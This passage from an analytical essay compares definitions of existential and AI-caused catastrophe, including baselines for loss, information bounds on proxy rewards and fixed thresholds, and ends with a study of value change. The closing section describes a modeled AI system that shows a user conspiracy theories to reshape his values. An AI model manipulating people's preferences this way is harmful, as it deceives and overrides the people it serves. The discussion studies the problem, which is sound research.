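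E = p + (1 − p)sE, so E = p/(1 − (1 − p)s).

If each collapse has a one in six chance (p) of leading to an existential catastrophe, and otherwise has a chance s of being followed by another collapse, the total risk is 18% when s is 10% and 29% when s is 50%. If another collapse always followed, an existential catastrophe would eventually be certain.

This indirect risk can exceed the direct one. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there were a 5% chance that a nuclear war set civilization back after the dangerous period, and a 10% existential risk when civilization went through that period again, the possibility of a setback would add 0.5 percentage points to existential risk.

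The second passage could be more or less dangerous than the first. Survivors might have fewer resources and worse institutions, and they might have lost earlier knowledge about making AI safe, since much of it exists only in digital files and the memories of a few specialists. But the collapse might also make them more careful, and they might learn from whatever records remained.

The argument also assumes that each passage carries a fresh risk. The one-in-six figure may instead reflect ignorance about a fixed fact, such as whether advanced AI is controllable at all. If so, a civilization that has succeeded once will succeed again, provided it can rediscover the methods it used. Giving the two possibilities equal weight puts the risk of a second passage at one in twelve.

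## What the loss is measured against

Any loss of value is measured against a baseline, and the models and definitions use different baselines. Case 6, the permanent plateau, shows how much the choice matters.

### One plateau, several reference points

The table gives the loss per step in case 6, ignoring the time the agent would need to reach the better state.

| Reference point | Reward per step at that point | Loss per step |
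|---|---|---|
| Status quo (income before the event) | 1 | 0 |
| Mentor who also misses the better state | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal policy, or the best future the agent could have had | 100 | 99 |
| Expected future, with a 10% chance of taking the open route | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Fixed threshold of badness, set at 0.5 | 0.5 | None, because 1 is above the threshold |

Plaut and colleagues measure loss against the mentor, and Kosoy measures it against the optimal policy. The optimal policy is a demanding standard, because almost everyone falls short of the best they could do, usually without disaster.

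Measuring the loss against the expected future is a compromise. If the event was unlikely beforehand and extinction is worth 0, closing the route removes 9.9 of the 10.9 the agent could expect, or 91%, which meets both of Greaves's suggested thresholds. If the agent had only a 1% chance of taking the route, the loss would be 0.99 out of 1.99, just under half, and would meet neither. Whether the plateau is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how likely the better future was.

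Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects to calling any such case an existential catastrophe. The term would cover a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads to other stars. Arepo thinks that how good future lives will be and how many there will be are very different questions, and that a single label obscures this. The objection is fair as a point about language, but an analyst who asks the two questions separately still needs a reference point to compare the answers with.

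### Between a useless agent and an arbitrary goal

Two papers from 2026 use a pair of reference values to separate catastrophic performance from merely disappointing performance. In the first, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026), a designer has a true reward function r*, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but can only give the agent an imperfect proxy for it. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy that scores best on the proxy.

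The upper reference value is the contemporary value, the best that any "uninformed" policy achieves on average. Such a policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences:

V₀ = sup_π E[Σₒ ρ*(o | π) r*(o)],

where ρ*(o | π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

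The lower reference value, the primordial value V̄, is what a highly capable agent achieves on average when it optimizes a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. If several such functions are available, V̄ uses the best of them. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. If σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that situation, the designer picks a safety threshold V† with

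V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀,

and performance below V† is catastrophic. The interval can be wide. If it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, one designer may set the threshold at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and an agent that performs at 0.85 is then catastrophic only for the second.

The main theorem gives a minimum for how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; proxy) ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

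I is the mutual information, measured here in bits. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent brings it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The function d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are independent of what the agent can attain.

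Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, an uninformed policy has a 90% chance of a safe outcome, and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose also that only one outcome in a million is attainable, so that the outcomes fall into a million groups and the designer doesn't know which group is attainable. To give the agent an even chance of a safe outcome, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in all.

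That is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, so the paper's conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on much more extreme numbers. For an agent that maintains the software of a power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. With V† at 0.5, the second factor in the bound reaches a terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion, which means the value of arbitrary outcomes would have to be almost exactly zero, with almost no variation.

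A second theorem accounts for the designer's ability to generalize. It groups outcomes into categories, each with a constant reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalizing helps little if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. But some categories may be broad and easy to reach, such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now". If a capable agent could reach one of them 90% of the time, the lower bound on the information needed in the toy case would fall to under 3 bits, though the designer might still need more.

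The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law in the paper, concerns weaker agents and adds a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies may turn out better than others, there is always a proxy and a level of optimization pressure that beat V₀, however few bits the proxy contains. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding either one.

An outcome here can be an entire history, but only its reward determines how catastrophic it is, regardless of whether the loss is permanent. A blackout that ends and one that never ends are equally catastrophic if the designer assigns them the same reward.

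### The world without the agent

In November the same researchers replaced both reference values in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They had come to see the arbitrary-goal benchmark as a problem because its validity depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They also rejected the worst case as a benchmark because it represents an agent that wants to do harm. For example, cutting down a rainforest is a disaster for the animals in it, but a smaller one than deliberately torturing them would be.

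The new upper reference is the baseline value, the expected discounted return if nobody deploys the agent:

V^∅ = E[Σₜ γᵗ r*(sₜ₊₁)], along the trajectory without the agent.

The lower one is the orthogonal value V^⊥, the expected return of a random trajectory that is independent of r* and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

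V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅.

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than if the agent had been absent. At η = 1, the agent has erased the actual world's entire advantage over a world unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to η = 1.

The paper calculates both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares with γ = 0.9. The reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Past human activity has brought the starting position fairly close to the good square, and the position tends to get closer without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a trajectory that ignores the reward is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is therefore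 0.5-catastrophic, and one that achieves 0.78 is 0.9-catastrophic.

A bad position on a grid is hardly a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. In a world of a billion cells with 440 types of block, a 12-symbol Python expression can give every arrangement the same probability. A random arrangement almost never contains a building anyone wants. Marklund and colleagues argue that no other program that short could describe a desirable city, or the kind of city the designer most detests. The orthogonal value is therefore disastrous but far better than the worst case.

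The argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues do prove that a simple distribution can't put much probability on a kind of state that few programs produce. But the bound includes a constant that varies with the language, and they leave open why simple states should be undesirable in the languages people use.

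The inequality has the same form as Greaves's, comparing a loss with a fraction of a larger loss. For Greaves the larger loss is extinction, and here it is the drop to the orthogonal value. These differ when some value doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose the modeled world contains distant aliens whose lives are worth 9,000 and a human future worth 1,000. Human extinction removes everything Greaves counts. An orthogonal trajectory would lack the aliens too, so if that trajectory is worth 0, the drop to it is 10,000. Extinction removes only 1,000 of that, which makes it 0.1-catastrophic.

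Like the March definition, this one does not require the loss to be permanent. If the orthogonal value in the test cases is 0 and γ = 0.999, the single large loss and the closed trap both reduce a baseline of 1,000 to 0, so each is 1-catastrophic. Raising γ to 0.9999 leaves the closed trap 1-catastrophic but makes the single loss only 0.1-catastrophic. The trap with an unused exit gets the same score as the closed trap at both discount factors.

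How the plateau is judged depends on what would have happened without the agent, which may differ from the status quo. If people would never have taken the better route, an agent that closes it does no harm by this measure. If they were about to take it, the baseline is 100 per step and the result is 0.99-catastrophic. This baseline seems better than present income because it counts progress people would have made anyway. However, it is an average over everything the designer is unsure of, so a large enough possible gain can offset a possible disaster. A design with an even chance of tripling the value of the future or reducing it to 0 has an expected value of 1.5 times the baseline, so it does not count as catastrophic.

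### Fixed thresholds

The simplest alternative is to set a utility threshold and call any outcome at or below it a catastrophe. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk*, which surveys definitions, attributes this idea to the philosopher Martin Peterson. If uᵢ(o) is the utility of outcome o for agent i, the outcome is catastrophic for that agent when uᵢ(o) ≤ n, for some threshold n. Peterson also considers versions that measure the distance from the best possible outcome or from the highest available expected utility, which again makes the optimal policy a reference point. Some economists define catastrophe by a level of consumption, or by a fall in consumption of a certain size.

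*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed threshold to AI. An agent's value function is η-catastrophic if, as the agent gets better at optimizing it, the expected value for humans ends up at or below η. This must hold for every starting distribution and method of optimization. Here η is a level of human value, whereas in the November definition it is a fraction. Full catastrophe means the worst attainable value.

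In Cross and colleagues' railway example, an agent controls two switches. The people in charge value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision and 0.4 an unnecessary detour. If training allows the agent's values to differ from theirs on one setting in four, the agent may rank the collision highest. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no state perfect, training excludes every fully catastrophic value function only if it allows no disagreement. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and allowing disagreement on one of them is enough to leave a catastrophic value function possible.

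The result is a clear warning about the worst case, but the threshold must be chosen carefully. At η = 0.4, an agent that always sends a train on the detour also counts as catastrophic. The definition does not distinguish a delay from a crash, or specify how the trains would have run without the agent.

Thresholds in absolute units also represent different relative losses over time. Arepo notes that one common usage counts $10 trillion in economic losses as a global catastrophe. The world economy grew about 2.5-fold in 20 years, so the same loss would have been about 2.5 times as large relative to output at the start of that period.

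Whether a loss counts as a catastrophe can also depend on how one counts outcomes. Stefánsson compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year. No single road accident comes close to any sensible threshold for a national catastrophe. The 552 deaths together may cross it, but only if they count as a single outcome, as they might if they all resulted from one decision about speed limits.

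Two other definitions in Stefánsson's survey avoid an absolute level. Under Ralph Keeney's definition, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at once is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Applying this definition requires precise probabilities, which nobody has for new technologies. Under Richard Posner's definition, a catastrophe must be so great and sudden a harm that it seems discontinuous with what came before. This excludes the plateau and any slow decline, however large the eventual loss.

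None of these definitions mentions recovery. Stefánsson adds that a threshold makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected utility, because crossing it has no significance beyond the utility lost. A threshold matters only to a decision-maker who treats catastrophes differently from other losses, and Peterson has proved that aversion to catastrophe in this sense violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory.

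### Who decides what is valuable

So far, case 6 has assumed a reward of 1 on the plateau and 100 in the better state. The formal models all start with a given reward too. Marklund and colleagues do treat r* as uncertain, but only because writing down one's preferences takes time. They assume a designer with enough time could do it. Philosophers disagree about what the numbers should be, however much time they have.

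Suppose that 10 billion people live on Earth at the plateau, and a trillion people live across many planets in the better state. In both, 99% of lives are good and 1% are as bad as the others are good. The table gives value in units of 10 billion good lives, except for the average view, where it gives value per person.

| View | Earth only | Many planets | Effect of closing the route |
|---|---|---|---|
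| Add up everyone's welfare | 0.98 | 98 | Loss of 97 |
| Average welfare per person | 0.98 | 0.98 | No loss |
| Add up, but suffering counts 200 times as much | −1.01 | −101 | Gain of 100 |

Even if everyone in this example agreed on the facts and the transition probabilities, they would still disagree about whether closing the route was a catastrophe, a matter of indifference or a rescue. Arepo, who favors adding up welfare, complains that the usual terminology presupposes that view. Under that terminology, it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted a theory on which there was no reason to create more happy people, and therefore stayed on Earth.

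The view in the third row also creates a problem for the yardsticks. On that view, extinction has a value of 0 and both futures have negative values. The right side of Greaves's inequality is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing satisfies it. Marklund and colleagues similarly note that their definition is meaningful only if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value.

Writers also disagree about whose welfare counts. Greaves mentions the view that humanity's early extinction would be good on balance because of the harm people do to other species. She suggests that someone who holds this view might set the benchmark by the value of human lives alone. The word "humanity" is also unclear. In a passage included in the discussion of Arepo's essay, Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that new kinds of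 moral agents would count as humanity too. One commenter replies that the word still leads readers to picture a future of humans. Greaves thinks that even if AI without any feelings replaced people, this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

### A definition without values

One response is to define existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, as "premature extinction" nearly does. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to her that this might have advantages. A descriptive definition might make the subject easier to discuss for scientists in fields that avoid explicit value judgments. It would also work differently when people disagree about values.

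Greaves doubts that either point is decisive. Scientists can study a particular event, such as a regime that uses AI to make itself permanent, without using the term "existential catastrophe". The evaluative concept explains why the event deserves study, but the study itself can be descriptive. When people disagree, she sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition. A descriptive definition lets them agree on which events are existential catastrophes while they argue about how bad these are, whereas with an evaluative definition they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events qualify.

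She is more sympathetic to adding some descriptive content, such as her condition of permanence, to an evaluative definition so that it directs attention to the cases that matter in practice. The choice still reflects someone's values and factual beliefs, as do the casualty threshold in the California law and, in relative reachability, the modeler's division of the world into states.

A descriptive definition is probably most useful when different people have to apply it in the same way, as with a law or a safety test. If people use it to decide what to prevent, it only postpones their disagreement about value.

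### When the event changes the evaluator

An event may also change the values people use to judge it. A regime that takes permanent control might raise children to admire it, until nobody wants the future it has closed off.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a decision process in which the evaluator's reward function can change and the agent can influence it. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. By his original values each exposure is worth −100, but the first one changes his values, and by the new ones each is worth 100. Doing nothing is worth 0 by his original values. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, the total depends on which Bob does the judging:

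| Whose values | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob's original values throughout | −1,000 |
| The values Bob has at each step | 800 |
| Bob's final values throughout | 1,000 |

The mathematics doesn't determine which total is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome, as when someone learns to enjoy a subject they used to dislike. They compare eight rules for choosing whose values count and find a flaw in each.

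Greaves's definition allows the evidence to vary with the evaluator and the time, but keeps the value function fixed. This matters for her condition that the loss be permanent. If a takeover changes people's values, most of the future's value is missing forever by the values they held before it, but nothing may be missing, even on the first day, by the values they hold afterwards. If the value function could vary too, the most thorough takeover would never count as a loss.

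Keeping the original values avoids this but creates another problem. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system that optimizes a person's initial values may lock them in and prevent changes the person would have had good reason to make. On a larger scale, an evaluator from a society that approved of slavery might have counted the permanent abolition of slavery as a permanent loss.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which values are legitimate. But the more those values conflict, the fewer policies pass, and in Bob's case only inaction does.
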